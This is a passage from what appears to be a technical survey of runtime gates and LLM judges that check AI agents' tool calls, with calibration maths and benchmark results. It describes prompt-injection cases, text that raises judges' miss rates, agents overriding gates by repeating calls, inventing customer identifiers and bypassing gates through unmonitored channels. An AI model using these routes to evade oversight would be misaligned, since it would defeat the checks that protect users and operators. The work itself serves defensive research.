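Suppose an organisation has a judge score 100 emails that contain personal data and 100 that don't, all addressed to unapproved recipients:

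| Score | Emails with personal data | Harmless emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 to 100 | 80 | 10 |
| 30 to 69 | 15 | 20 |
| 0 to 29 | 5 | 70 |

With a threshold of 70, the gate misses 20% of the violations and blocks 10% of the harmless emails. Lowering the threshold to 30 reduces the miss rate to 5% but raises the false-block rate to 30%. At a threshold of 0, the gate blocks every email, so it misses no violations. A gate can also reach points in between by making some decisions at random. If it always blocks the top group and blocks the middle group half the time, it misses 12.5% of the violations and blocks 20% of the harmless emails. Joining these points gives the trade-off curve, which statisticians call an ROC curve.

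Ray uses a theorem that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933 to show that no rule using the same information can do better than the best such curve. The example shows why this holds. Suppose the gate's only information about an email is which of the three groups it is in. Blocking the top group catches eight violations for each harmless email it stops. The ratio is 0.75 for the middle group and about 0.07 for the bottom group. Blocking the groups in that order therefore catches more violations with the fewest false blocks. To catch 95 of the 100 violations, the gate has to block the top two groups, which also stops 30 harmless emails. Blocking the top and bottom groups instead would catch only 85 violations and stop 80 harmless emails.

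The best achievable curve depends on what information the gate has. If the gate has only one judge's score, no further processing of that score can beat the score's curve. A better judge that reads the same email can produce a score with a better curve, but no judge that reads only the email's text can beat the text's own curve.

Ray tested how much extra information can help, using 123 pairs of tool calls. The two calls in each pair were identical, as were the instructions behind them, but one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output, which has no authority to give instructions. A judge given only the call would have to score both versions the same. When the judges were also given the instruction's source, a 7-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised version higher in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and scored the rest equally, while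 a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored every pair equally. Extra information cannot make the best possible rule worse, but a particular judge may fail to use it.

### Errors over a whole task

A miss rate that sounds low for one action can be high for a whole task. Write β for the miss rate and *H* for the number of steps. If every step is a violation and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

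1 − (1 − β)^*H*.

If a check independently misses each violation with probability β = 5%, and all ten steps of a task are violations, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Most tasks contain far fewer violations. If each step has an independent probability *q* of being a violation, the chance of at least one miss over *H* steps is 1 − (1 − *q*β)^*H*. With *q* = 10%, the chance over ten steps falls to about 5%.

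The 40% figure suits an agent that an attacker controls, since it may attempt a violation at every step. But the judge's errors may not be independent. If the agent proposes the same email ten times and the judge gives it the same score each time, the chance of any miss stays at 5%, but when the judge does miss, all ten copies go out. However the errors are related, the chance of at least one miss can't exceed *H*β, which is 50% here.

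False blocks also add up over a task. If a check wrongly blocks 30% of harmless emails and its errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that it blocks at least one in a task that needs ten.

### Choosing a threshold from known violations

Conformal calibration is a statistical method for choosing the threshold from examples. Ray applies it to gates in four steps:

1. The organisation chooses a target δ, the highest acceptable chance that a task contains a missed violation. Dividing by the maximum number of steps gives a target of δ/*H* for each step.
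2. It collects *n* known violations, and the judge scores each one.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
4. It calculates (*n* + 1)δ/*H* and rounds down to a whole number *k*. The *k*-th lowest score becomes the threshold, and the gate blocks every action that scores at least that much. If *k* is 0, the gate blocks everything.

Suppose the organisation has 99 emails that broke P1, considers one email at a time and accepts a 10% miss rate. Then *k* is 100 × 0.1 = 10, so the tenth-lowest score becomes the threshold. If a new violation resembles the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The gate misses it only if it lands in one of the ten lowest places, which has a probability of 10%. (Ties can only lower this figure, because the gate blocks scores equal to the threshold.)

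This argument doesn't depend on how good the judge is or how its scores are distributed. Errors within a task needn't be independent either, because the method adds up the risk from each step. Ray simulated 20-step tasks in which the premise held by design. With targets of 5% and 10%, misses occurred in 4.9% and 9.5% of tasks.

The guarantee applies to the average miss rate across possible samples of known violations. One sample of 99 violations could easily produce a threshold that misses 7% of all violations, and another a threshold that misses 13%, and the organisation wouldn't know which it had.

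The method also needs many examples when tasks are long. For a 5% target over ten steps, the target per step is 0.5%, and *k* stays at 0 until the organisation has 199 known violations. The organisation can avoid dividing the target by *H* if it calibrates on whole tasks, using the lowest score among the violations in each one. But then it needs complete tasks that resemble the ones its agent will perform.

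The certificate depends on violations in deployment resembling the ones used for calibration. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new violations together would not change their statistical pattern. If the 99 emails all contained passport or card numbers, the certificate does not cover "The guest in room 12 can't have nuts". The resemblance can also weaken if blocked agents change what they propose next, or if the organisation adds new agents.

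Calibration does not limit false blocks because it uses no harmless emails. A gate that blocks every email misses no harmful ones, so it meets every target. Ray recommends reporting such a result as vacuous, since the organisation could have achieved it without a judge.

### Twenty-three judges on 132 instructions

Ray compared 23 judges on 132 items from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. The judges included open models, commercial models and models built as guards. Ninety-seven of the items were ordinary user requests, and 35 were goals an attacker wanted the agent to pursue. Ray split the items in half 500 times, each time choosing thresholds on one half and testing them on the other.

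At a 5% target, every judge's threshold blocked everything, and even a perfect judge's would have, because there were too few examples. The method needs at least 19 violations before *k* reaches 1 at that target, and each half contained only 17 or 18.

At a 10% target, *k* was 1, so the lowest-scoring violation in the calibration half set the threshold. A single violation that the judge scores as harmless can therefore lower the threshold enough to block most legitimate work. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from 2024, missed 1.0% of violations and falsely blocked 78% of ordinary requests (95% interval 66% to 90%). Relaxing the target to 20% raised Gemma's estimated miss rate to 13.8%, but the upper limit was 26.4%, so the result doesn't confirm that the judge met the target.

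The items were text instructions, without the tool call or the events that led to it. Many of an attacker's goals are ordinary requests that come from the wrong person, and Ray notes that several low-scoring ones gave no sign of their origin. A judge in a real gate could have more information.

Some judges did much better on a set of 60 tool calls that Ray assembled. With a 10% target, a 7-billion-parameter model missed 6.4% of violations and falsely blocked only 3% of compliant calls. A 3-billion-parameter model falsely blocked 58%, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model blocked everything. Because the set is small and Ray's own, the 3% is weak evidence about performance elsewhere, but it shows that judges don't always have a false-block rate as high as 78%.

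A judge's performance on one kind of violation does not reliably predict its performance on another. Llama Guard 3, a model built to classify harmful content, caught 85% of the violations among the 60 calls and 54% of those from AgentDojo, with false-block rates of 9% and 10%. A judge's size did not reliably predict its performance either. On AgentDojo, none of the other 22 judges was clearly better than Gemma-2-9B, though 132 items are too few to show that the best ones are equally good.

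### Text that misleads the judge

A judge reads text that other people may have written, such as an incoming email or a web page. Text placed there can make it miss more violations. Ray added the same short text to all 35 AgentDojo violations and left the threshold at 50. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in this test. Gemma-2-9B's went from 23% to 80%. For the other three judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

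Calibration on ordinary violations doesn't protect against this, because violations with added text no longer resemble the calibration examples. Ray gives a limit on how far the certificate weakens. Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate, at any threshold, that an attacker can cause with a fixed amount of text. The chance that a task contains a missed violation is then at most

min(1, δ + *H*η).

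With a 5% target, ten steps and an η of 2 percentage points, the limit rises from 5% to 25%. With an η of 10 points, it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. For the eight affected judges, the measured increases would make the limit useless even for a five-step task. The certificate would then no longer rule out every attack succeeding, though some may still fail.

An organisation that knew η could compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, δ/*H* − η. For a ten-step task with a 5% target, this works only if η is below half a percentage point. Testing a few texts can't establish an upper bound on η, because an attacker might find a more effective text. Ray lists a method for verifying such a bound as an open problem. P2 and P3 avoid this difficulty because their rules check amounts, recipients, dates and a revocation bit, so the wording of an email can't change the verdict.

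### Google's plain-language rules

Google offers a gate that uses a language model as the judge for every rule. It calls the rules semantic governance policies, and their public preview began on 29 June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. An administrator writes a rule in plain English, such as one that forbids automated refunds above 75 dollars. The judge reads the English text each time the agent proposes a tool call, and Google Cloud doesn't translate the rule into a policy language.

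The enforcement point, Agent Gateway, intercepts the output of the agent's model. It sends the proposed call, the rules and the conversation to the policy engine, where the judge checks whether the call follows the rules and matches the user's request. If either check fails, the engine replaces the call with a denial message. Administrators can switch off the second check.

Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes Google's example of a finance team's agent whose one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. The judge permits an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. In another case, hidden text in a planning document tells the agent to delete draft forecasts, and the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it. Nobody had to anticipate the attack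 and write a rule about deletions, which is an advantage over Cedar or Rego.

Deepti Sehrawat, an engineer at Google, wrote that verdicts "may vary" because a language model produces them, and advised customers to test the rules before enforcing them and to keep their other controls. The logs record each verdict with the judge's stated reason, but an auditor who submits the same call again might get a different verdict.

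For testing, Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a dry run mode that records verdicts without blocking calls. An organisation could have people label the recorded calls to estimate the rates of false blocks and missed violations. Ordinary traffic contains few violations, though, so this would measure false blocks much better than misses. Built-in metrics, which Google added in August, count how often the judge allows and denies calls, but those counts alone don't show whether its verdicts were correct.

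The gate also doesn't evaluate streamed output, which some models send piece by piece as they generate it. A developer who turns on streaming to make an agent feel faster gets either an error or no verdict, and a missing verdict violates complete mediation.

Google Cloud advises administrators to write rules with exact limits, because the judge handles "$50" better than "reasonable". That is sensible advice for this product, but Cedar can enforce an exact limit on a named field without a judge. One example in the guidance is a rule that no marketing campaign may start without a manager's approval. The user writes that a manager has approved the budget, the judge finds this statement in the conversation, and the gate allows a 50,000-dollar campaign. A user who invented the approval would presumably get the same verdict. A coded rule could instead check for an approval in a system where only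 managers can create one.

### Exact rules that cover less

Google itself uses exact rules where it can. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a sample customer-service agent that Google published. In the demonstration, a customer with a 149-dollar order tells the agent to refund 10,000 dollars. A deterministic check outside the model limits the amount and stops the refund, however persuasive the customer is. But such a limit would still allow a 149-dollar refund to someone who invents a fault in the product.

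Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a similar division in the company's Gemini assistant. Classifiers and the model look for planted instructions. Because no detector catches all of them, fixed rules also restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to.

An organisation could enforce a version of P1 without a judge, but the exact versions either block too much or miss too much:

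| Rule for emails to unapproved recipients | What it misses | What it falsely blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block every email | Nothing | Every harmless email, such as a question about parking |
| Block text in the format of a passport or card number | Personal data in any other form, such as a guest's allergy | Text that happens to have the same format, such as a booking reference |
| Block if the judge's score reaches the threshold | Depends on the judge and threshold, and can rise under attack | Depends on the judge and threshold |

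Of these options, only blocking every email is sound for P1 as written. It is the right choice if a single leak would be disastrous and the assistant rarely needs to write to strangers. But it would make the email tool nearly useless for an assistant that books hotels, and a judge with a known error rate is probably better there.

Ray recommends using code to test every condition it can and a judge only for the rest. For P1, the gate can check the approved list, then block known number formats, and send only the remaining emails to the judge. An exact counter can also limit how many chances the judge has to fail. If the assistant may send at most three emails a day to unapproved recipients, a 5% miss rate, again assuming independent errors, gives a 14% chance of a leak even if all three contain personal data, compared with 40% for ten emails. If an attacker finds text that defeats the judge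 every time, the counter still stops the fourth email that day.

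## What agents do after a refusal

A judge's miss rate and false-block rate measure its verdicts on single proposals and leave out what the agent proposes next. Suppose the assistant tries to email the user's passport number to a hotel and the gate refuses. The assistant might send the email without the number, ask the user what to do, or enter the number in the hotel's booking form instead. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate as a search operator. Each rejection leads to another proposal, so the gate's rule affects which plans the agent can reach.

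### Two agents with identical logs

Ray illustrates the problem with two imaginary agents, A and B, that take two steps per task. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so the gate can't tell violations from harmless actions. In this example, 20% of each agent's first proposals are violations, and the second proposal is always harmless if the first goes ahead. Without a gate, A and B produce identical logs.

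Agents A and B differ only after a block. A then always proposes something harmless, while half of B's second proposals are new violations. A gate that must catch every violation has to block every first proposal from both agents. It can allow A's second proposal but must also block B's. On average, it blocks 0.8 harmless actions per task for A and 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 for B. If *q* is the share of violations among first proposals and *p* the share among B's second proposals, these averages are 1 − *q* for A and (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) for B.

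The ungated logs and the judge's scores are the same for both agents, so no analysis of them can correctly estimate the gate's effect on both. A replay can still show where a gate would first intervene, because a gated agent behaves like an ungated one until the first block. After that point, the log shows only what happened without the block. The same limit applies to the medical-records test by Mondl and colleagues, and to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tests rules about sequences of calls offline on existing security benchmarks.

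A gate's own refusals can also provide information for its later decisions. In another of Ray's examples, 40% of first proposals get a high risk score, and 80% of those are violations. The other 60% get a low score, and 20% of those are violations. If the gate allows the first proposal, the task ends; otherwise, the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets a low score. The second proposal is a violation in 60% of cases when the first score was high and in 2% when it was low.

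A gate that blocks only high scores lets a violation through in 36% of tasks, 12% from first proposals and 24% from retries. If it also blocks every retry that follows a high score, the figure falls to 12%. To lower it to 5%, the best gate that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per task, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and the attempt number.

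For known behaviour like this, Ray derives a rule for when to block:

λ*p* − *w*(1 − *p*) ≥ Γ.

Here *p* is the probability that the proposal is a violation, λ is the weight given to a violation, and *w* is the loss from blocking a harmless action. Γ is the expected loss over the rest of the task after a block, minus the expected loss after an approval. If Γ is zero, the rule reduces to an ordinary threshold on *p*. Estimating Γ for a real agent requires running the agent with a gate.

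### Fewer attacks and fewer finished tasks

Ray ran such a test on AgentDojo with a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, using planted text meant to redirect it. Each of two gates scored every proposed call and dropped any whose score reached a threshold. Ray ran 949 episodes with each gate and 949 with no gate.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
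| Lighter (7B judge) | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Stricter (3B judge) | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate clearly reduced attacks, while the lighter gate's effect could be due to chance. In the 560 office-task episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the stricter gate still blocked 85% of calls and lowered task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Ray then reran 389 pairs of a task and an attacker's goal and compared the outcomes pair by pair. In 34 pairs the attack succeeded only without the stricter gate, and in 5 it succeeded only with it. Ray attributes these five to the fact that a blocked call can shift the agent onto a path that leads to a different attack. For the lighter gate, the corresponding counts were 29 and 22, so 51 individual outcomes changed even though the total number of successful attacks fell by only 7.

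The five attacks are some evidence that blocking changes what the agent does later, but not the proof Ray takes them to be, because the number of successful attacks also changed between two runs with the same settings. It went from 45 to 38 without a gate and from 4 to 9 with the stricter gate. Some of the five may therefore be ordinary variation. Running the ungated agent twice and comparing the outcomes pair by pair would show how much variation to expect.

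A judge's results on isolated proposals also poorly predicted its effect on a working agent. No other judge had clearly beaten Gemma-2-9B on AgentDojo's instructions. When Gemma-2-9B guarded the agent on banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 of 144, and task completion fell from 41% to 33%.

### When blocking raises task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that a gate can help agents complete more tasks. They used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Palumbo and colleagues tested PCAS. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the company's policy forbids it. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

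Their gate has four exact checks, which read the database before a change goes through. They test whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the rules, whether a call would change the number of passengers, and whether the agent has read the record it is trying to change. If a check fails, the agent receives the reason in place of the tool's result.

| Test | Without checks | With checks |
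| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, 50 tasks run 5 times | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 50 tasks run 15 times with new random seeds | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 50 tasks run 5 times | 61.2% | 71.6% |

In the first test, the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. The GPT-5.2 result is less certain, because nobody has repeated it and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

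The first test had 31 more successes with the checks than without. Of these, 25 came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something. The other six came from tasks in which no check blocked anything, so the checks can't have caused them. The checks therefore likely account for about 10 of the 12.4 points.

The checks also differed in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the benchmark's reference solution and found that all 161 of the cancellation check's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage check's 42 were. They credit the cancellation check with nearly all of the gain. Their removal test supports this only weakly, since removing that check from a set of five lowered success by 2 points. Removing any one of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points, which suggests that several checks did more harm than good.

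These results are compatible with Ray's because the gates made different numbers of mistakes and the benchmarks score a correct block differently. Ray's stricter gate blocked most of the calls the agent needed. The airline checks made 132 rejections, which affected only 83 of the 250 runs.

In AgentDojo, blocking an attack protects the user but doesn't complete the user's task, so even perfect blocking doesn't raise task success. In the airline tasks, a forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong and the task fails, so blocking the cancellation can be enough for the task to succeed. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a case in which a customer demands a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate blocks the call, the agent explains the rule and doesn't give in when the customer asks for a supervisor, and the task counts as a success because the database is unchanged.

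A gate raises task success when it prevents more task failures than it causes. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already reject many forbidden calls, so a gate has few failures left to prevent. Reddy and colleagues tested retail checks on eight tasks, and the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

How often rules block an agent also depends on the kinds of mistakes it makes. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) replayed runs of two models through the same rules. The rules would have blocked something in 24 of 100 runs of Qwen3-235B, but in 7 of 200 runs of the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. The smaller model's mistakes were mostly wrong details in permitted calls, such as the wrong flight, which eligibility rules can't catch.

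### Reasons and retries

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of their gain may come from the explanation given with each refusal. Sankar and colleagues tested this with five Qwen models on τ²-bench. They compared a bare refusal, which told agents only that the call had not run, with a fuller message that named the broken rule and gave a hint. With the fuller message, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and agents recovered from 48 denied actions, up from 34 but still only 9.1% of all denied actions.

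Task success was 72.7% without a guard, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations. Each model attempted each task once per setting, so small differences may be due to chance. The largest model did worse with explanations than with bare refusals (71.2% versus 75.9%).

Explanations can also help an attacker. *KAIJU* (2026) describes a system that reports a blocked call to the model only as a generic failure, so that the model can't use the reason to rephrase the command or look for gaps in the rules. Hiding the reason matters more for a judge than for an exact rule such as P2. An agent under an attacker's control could use a judge's stated reasons to find wording that gets a low score, but knowing about the 500-dollar cap doesn't help an agent exceed it.

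Designers also have to decide what happens when an agent keeps proposing forbidden actions. In one of the airline tasks, GPT-4o-mini failed all five runs because it kept getting the same refusal. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents a gate that, after flagging a call twice, tells the agent to reply to the user instead of calling the tool again.

Letting the agent override the gate is riskier. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* includes a setup where the gate warns the agent but lets the call through if the agent repeats it. The agent overrode 8 of 30 warnings.

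*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which found that blocking most unsafe actions left few tasks both safe and correct, used a similar design. Two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, handled airline and retail tasks, and each model judged its own proposed actions. If the judge rejected three attempts in one turn, the software accepted the last one so that the task could continue. That gate is unsound even if the judge never makes a mistake, because an agent can get a forbidden action through by persisting.

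After at least one block, agents completed 21% of tasks in the best case and almost none in the worst. In many of the unsafe completions, agents got past the identity check with invented customer identifiers. The paper inconsistently describes its best-known figure, 94%, as both the share of forbidden actions intercepted and the share of episodes with an interception.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. They suggest that agents fail after a block because refusals are rare in their training data. A refusal would put the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes, which lead to even less familiar situations. Nobody has tested this explanation on gated agents.

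Gates can cause failures when an agent retries an action. *NOMOS* describes a case in which a customer confirms a booking, the booking tool fails because of a data-format error, and the agent tries again without telling the customer. The gate blocks the second attempt because the confirmation covered only the first, so the agent passes the customer to a human. The rule is strict, but it prevents retries from gradually departing from what the customer approved.

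A badly written rule can also make recovery impossible. In another case, a model translating a retail policy into code wrote a rule that blocked the tools for identifying a customer until the agent had identified the customer. This would have stopped the agent from doing anything in any conversation, but the compiler detected the circularity and removed those tools from the rule.

### Agents that start in violation

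The gates described so far keep a system within the rules if it starts there. But an agent may take over a system that already breaks the rules, such as a power grid with overloaded lines, and need several actions to repair it. A gate that allows only actions that remove every overload will block the first of these actions. The gate needs a definition of progress that applies while violations remain.

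A gate that checks only the total overload, an obvious measure, can allow an action that nearly doubles the overload on one line. Suppose two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, and the agent proposes an action that changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1. The gate allows the action because the total falls from 20 to 19.1.

Zhou and colleagues prove that every other single score has a similar problem. Moving from overloads of (20, 0) to (9, 9) overloads a new line, and moving back more than doubles an existing overload. Under any single score, one state is at least as good as the other, so a gate that allows every step that doesn't worsen the score allows at least one of these moves.

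Their system, SiLR, compares violations line by line. It applies each proposed action to a copy of the grid simulator, calculates the resulting power flows and checks three conditions:

- The tool and its arguments are valid.
- No new line becomes overloaded.
- No existing overload grows by more than 5%, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding.

If all three hold, the action runs on the real system, which in these tests is also a simulator. Otherwise the agent can propose something else, up to three times per step. The main tests used Qwen3-14B with a limit of eight steps and included only scenarios that needed more than one action.

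| Gate allows a step if | Recoveries in 3 scenarios (21 runs) | Recoveries in all 24 scenarios (120 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No overload remains | 0 | 0 |
| The total overload grows by at most 5% | 9 | 96 |
| No new line becomes overloaded | 20 | 113 |
| SiLR's three conditions hold | 21 | 120 |

The second row shows the best of four limits on the total. Without a gate, the agent recovered once in the 21 runs.

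The first row contains zeros because no single action could repair the chosen scenarios. The 21 runs cover only three scenarios, each repeated seven times, and the advantage over the total-based gate is smaller across all 24. That advantage is still too consistent across scenarios to be chance.

More agents recovered with SiLR's gate than with the total-based gate, even though SiLR's is stricter. The total-based gate accepts the first action that lowers the total, which can leave the agent in a state where it makes no further progress. SiLR rejects some of those actions, so the agent has to look for another from the same starting point. In one scenario, the agent got stuck in a state from which recovery was still possible. A conventional planning program started from that state and removed every overload.

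SiLR would also reject a change from (20, 0) to (1, 1) because it overloads a line that was previously within its limit, although many operators would welcome the change. This strictness could block every route to recovery in some systems, but Zhou and colleagues checked 689 recoverable states with both voltage and line violations and found a permitted route from each.

SiLR is guaranteed to create no new overloads only if the simulator predicts the real result exactly. In the tests it did, because the gate used a copy of the same simulator. On a real grid, an error in the model could make a harmful action look safe. The 5% allowance can also compound. An overload that grows by 5% in each of eight steps ends up 48% larger, even though the gate's rules permit every step.

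SiLR doesn't guarantee recovery either. An agent that keeps proposing tiny changes can satisfy the three conditions indefinitely without repairing anything. The method is also of little use for violations that later actions can't reverse, such as an email that has already exposed a passport number.

### What a test of a gate should report

Sah and colleagues count a task as a safe success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule:

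safe success rate = (1/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ(1 − *v*ᵢ),

where *n* is the number of tasks, *r*ᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task *i*, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if it broke a rule along the way. Suppose an ungated agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 20 of those. With a gate, it completes 45 and breaks no rules. Ordinary task success falls by 15 points, while safe success rises from 40% to 45%. An evaluation should report both, along with violations in the tasks that the agent failed, since an agent can leak a database and still not finish its work.

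Ray proposes a minimum standard for reports on gates, which asks for:

- the rule language, the conditions that the gate can test exactly, and the data it trusts;
- the miss and false-block rates at the threshold in use, because a summary of the whole trade-off curve can hide poor performance there;
- whether the agent can tell that the gate has blocked a call, with results from running the same tasks with and without the gate;
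- the source of the calibration examples, and how far an attacker could raise the miss rate.

The evidence on retries suggests that a report should also state what the agent learns about why an action was refused, and what the software does when the agent runs out of attempts. If the gate then lets the action through, the report should count a missed violation, even if the gate blocked the same action three times before.

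## Guarantees when the agents differ

A large company may run dozens of agents from different suppliers, built on different models. It needs to know whether a guarantee established with one agent holds for the others.

### Five kinds of difference

| Difference | Example | What it affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | One agent uses a small open model, another a frontier model | How often each proposes violations, and what it does after a refusal |
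| Framework and action format | One agent pays through an API, another fills in a form on the bank's website | Whether the gate intercepts the action and recognises it as a payment |
| Permissions | The accounting agent can read payroll data, the sales agent can email customers | What the agents can do together that neither can do alone |
| Aims | Two departments' agents draw on one budget for different projects | Whether they compete for the same permitted actions |
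| Operator | A supplier's agent negotiates with the company's agent | Who controls the gate, and whose actions it records |

When a company relies on instructions, the rate of violations depends heavily on the model. In tests reported in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding the company's policy to the prompt lowered violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases, with the remaining rate ranging from 25% to 85% across models. The rules also depended on facts in the company's records that the models never received, so even a model that tried to follow every instruction could break them.

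### An argument that covers every agent

A gate that is sound in Ray's sense prevents violations for every possible stream of proposals, and therefore for every agent. For an exact rule such as P2, the cap of 500 dollars per recipient per day, the gate commits an action only if the history would still be permitted afterwards. That check doesn't depend on the agent's model, its aims or how it reacts to refusals. The guarantee also covers several agents at once, because their proposals form a single stream in the order the gate handles them. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) presents a similar proof that makes no assumption about how the model behaves.

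The argument does depend on four premises about the gate:

- Every action passes through it.
- Its record of each action contains everything the rule needs.
- Its history is complete and current.
- It tests the rule's conditions exactly.

Differences between agents can undermine any of these.

Transparency carries over only for the agents as a group. A transparent gate never alters the agents' combined sequence of proposals if that sequence complies, but it can block one agent because of what another did. Suppose one agent has paid an electrician 300 dollars today and a second agent proposes paying the same electrician another 300. The second payment would comply if the second agent were the only one, but the gate has to block it because the total would be 600 dollars, which is over the limit.

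### One agent outside the gate

When agents share a rule, one agent that bypasses the gate can break it for all of them. Suppose the assistant pays the electrician 500 dollars through the gate, and a second agent pays another 300 by logging in to the bank's website. The gate correctly evaluates every proposal it receives, but the electrician gets 800 dollars.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate for 14 agent frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go. In its Python example, a developer adds two lines of code, which modify the libraries the agent uses to call its model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the modified library holds the call and sends it to a server. The server extracts all the text from the call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks or leaks, and then applies the organisation's own rules. It can allow the call, block it or hold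 it for a person to review.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries with an "or" condition, which resembled a common attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. The attacks used documented techniques, mostly from the categories that AEGIS's patterns target, so the perfect score provides little evidence about new kinds of attack.

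It also provides little evidence about how frameworks differ, because Yuan and colleagues don't report results for each one. They state that AEGIS doesn't cover calls made outside the modified libraries. An agent that writes and runs its own programs can therefore bypass the gate partway through a task. Zheng and colleagues found the same gap in other gates on tool calls.

An organisation can't route every agent's actions through a check that can block them. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes attaching a certificate to each action, with the same fields whatever software runs the agent. The certificate records who authorised the action, whether a person approved it, and whether withholding approval could have stopped it. Approval gives a stronger guarantee when the agent has to wait for it before acting than when the system recording it only detects the action afterwards.

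Wang tested this on 24 scenarios, replaying each in four types of agent software to produce 96 cases. In each case, the method chose between allowing the action, simulating it first, asking for approval and blocking it. It chose correctly in all 96 cases, while fixed rules did so in 58.3%. Wang keeps the scenarios and thresholds private, so outsiders can't check how closely the method was tuned to them.

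In a quarter of the cases, the agents' software could report actions but offered little or no way to stop them beforehand, so a correct decision to block one may come too late. Across all the cases, only 51.6% of the expected records from the agents' software were available.

### One record for actions in different formats

A payment can reach a gate as an API call, a shell command or a series of clicks on a website. If the company wrote P2 separately for each format, every version would need the same running total. Normalisation translates each action into a common record, so one rule applies to every format.

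Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, use a record with nine fields. For a sales agent that emails a budget report to a customer, it might contain:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Session | Quarterly budget task |
| Agent | Sales agent |
| Channel | Tool call |
| Action type | Send an email |
| Target | A customer's address |
| Payload | The message and the report |
| Provenance | The report contains figures from the payroll service |
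| Other context | The rules that apply to this session |
| Time | 14:05 |

The gate evaluates its rules on this record. If it allows the action, the original call or click goes ahead in its own format. To add agents that use a new channel, a developer writes code to intercept their actions and fill in the fields, and the existing rules usually need no changes. The company can also add a rule for all its agents at once. Chen and colleagues added six rules to a running system, and each blocked its target action without any change to the agents.

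*N*(*a*) denotes the record of action *a*. A rule evaluated on records can be exact only if, after the same history, the correct verdict is the same for any two actions with the same record. If *N* keeps a payment's amount but drops its currency, payments of 500 dollars and 500 pounds have identical records. After the same history, the gate gives both payments the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them because P2 permits only the payment in dollars.

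Inconsistent names can cause the same problem, as with the mismatched agent identifiers in Microsoft's toolkit. If one agent pays "Sparks Electrical" and another pays the same firm by account number, the gate may keep two totals and allow 500 dollars against each.

In Wang's tests, the number of correct decisions fell from 96 to 84 when the method lacked the fields describing where an action's effects would go, such as whether the destination was public and whether the agent was using a company account.

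### Three permitted steps that leak payroll data

Chen and colleagues use an example with three agents to show why a shared history is needed. An accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses the data in a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. Each agent has permission for its own step, but together they send payroll data outside the company. The sales agent may not know where the figures came from.

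OpenAgentFlow stores sensitive values when a tool returns them or they appear on a screen it monitors. When the sales agent proposes its email, the gate searches the text for those values and blocks the email if it finds one. These exact checks use only what was recorded at the gate's own interception points, not an agent's claims about where data came from. This is useful when the agents come from different suppliers, since the checks don't depend on any of them to report its sources.

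In one test, an agent looked up a contact's phone number and email address. The gate then blocked a calendar note and an email that contained these details, but allowed a note and an email that contained only the meeting's agenda. PCAS would have counted all four as influenced by the contact's details, because it treats everything a model writes as dependent on everything it has read.

Searching for stored values also misses more leaks. Suppose two salaries are 61,250 and 58,750 dollars, and the finance agent reports their average, 60,000. Neither stored value appears in the email, so the search finds nothing. The gate keeps values only for the current session. If the sales agent sends the report in a new session the next day, the gate may no longer have the payroll figures to compare it with.

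### Exact checks followed by two judges

OpenAgentFlow checks each action in up to four stages:

- T1 applies explicit rules, such as which tools an agent may use, and can require a later review.
- T2 compares the payload with sensitive patterns and stored values.
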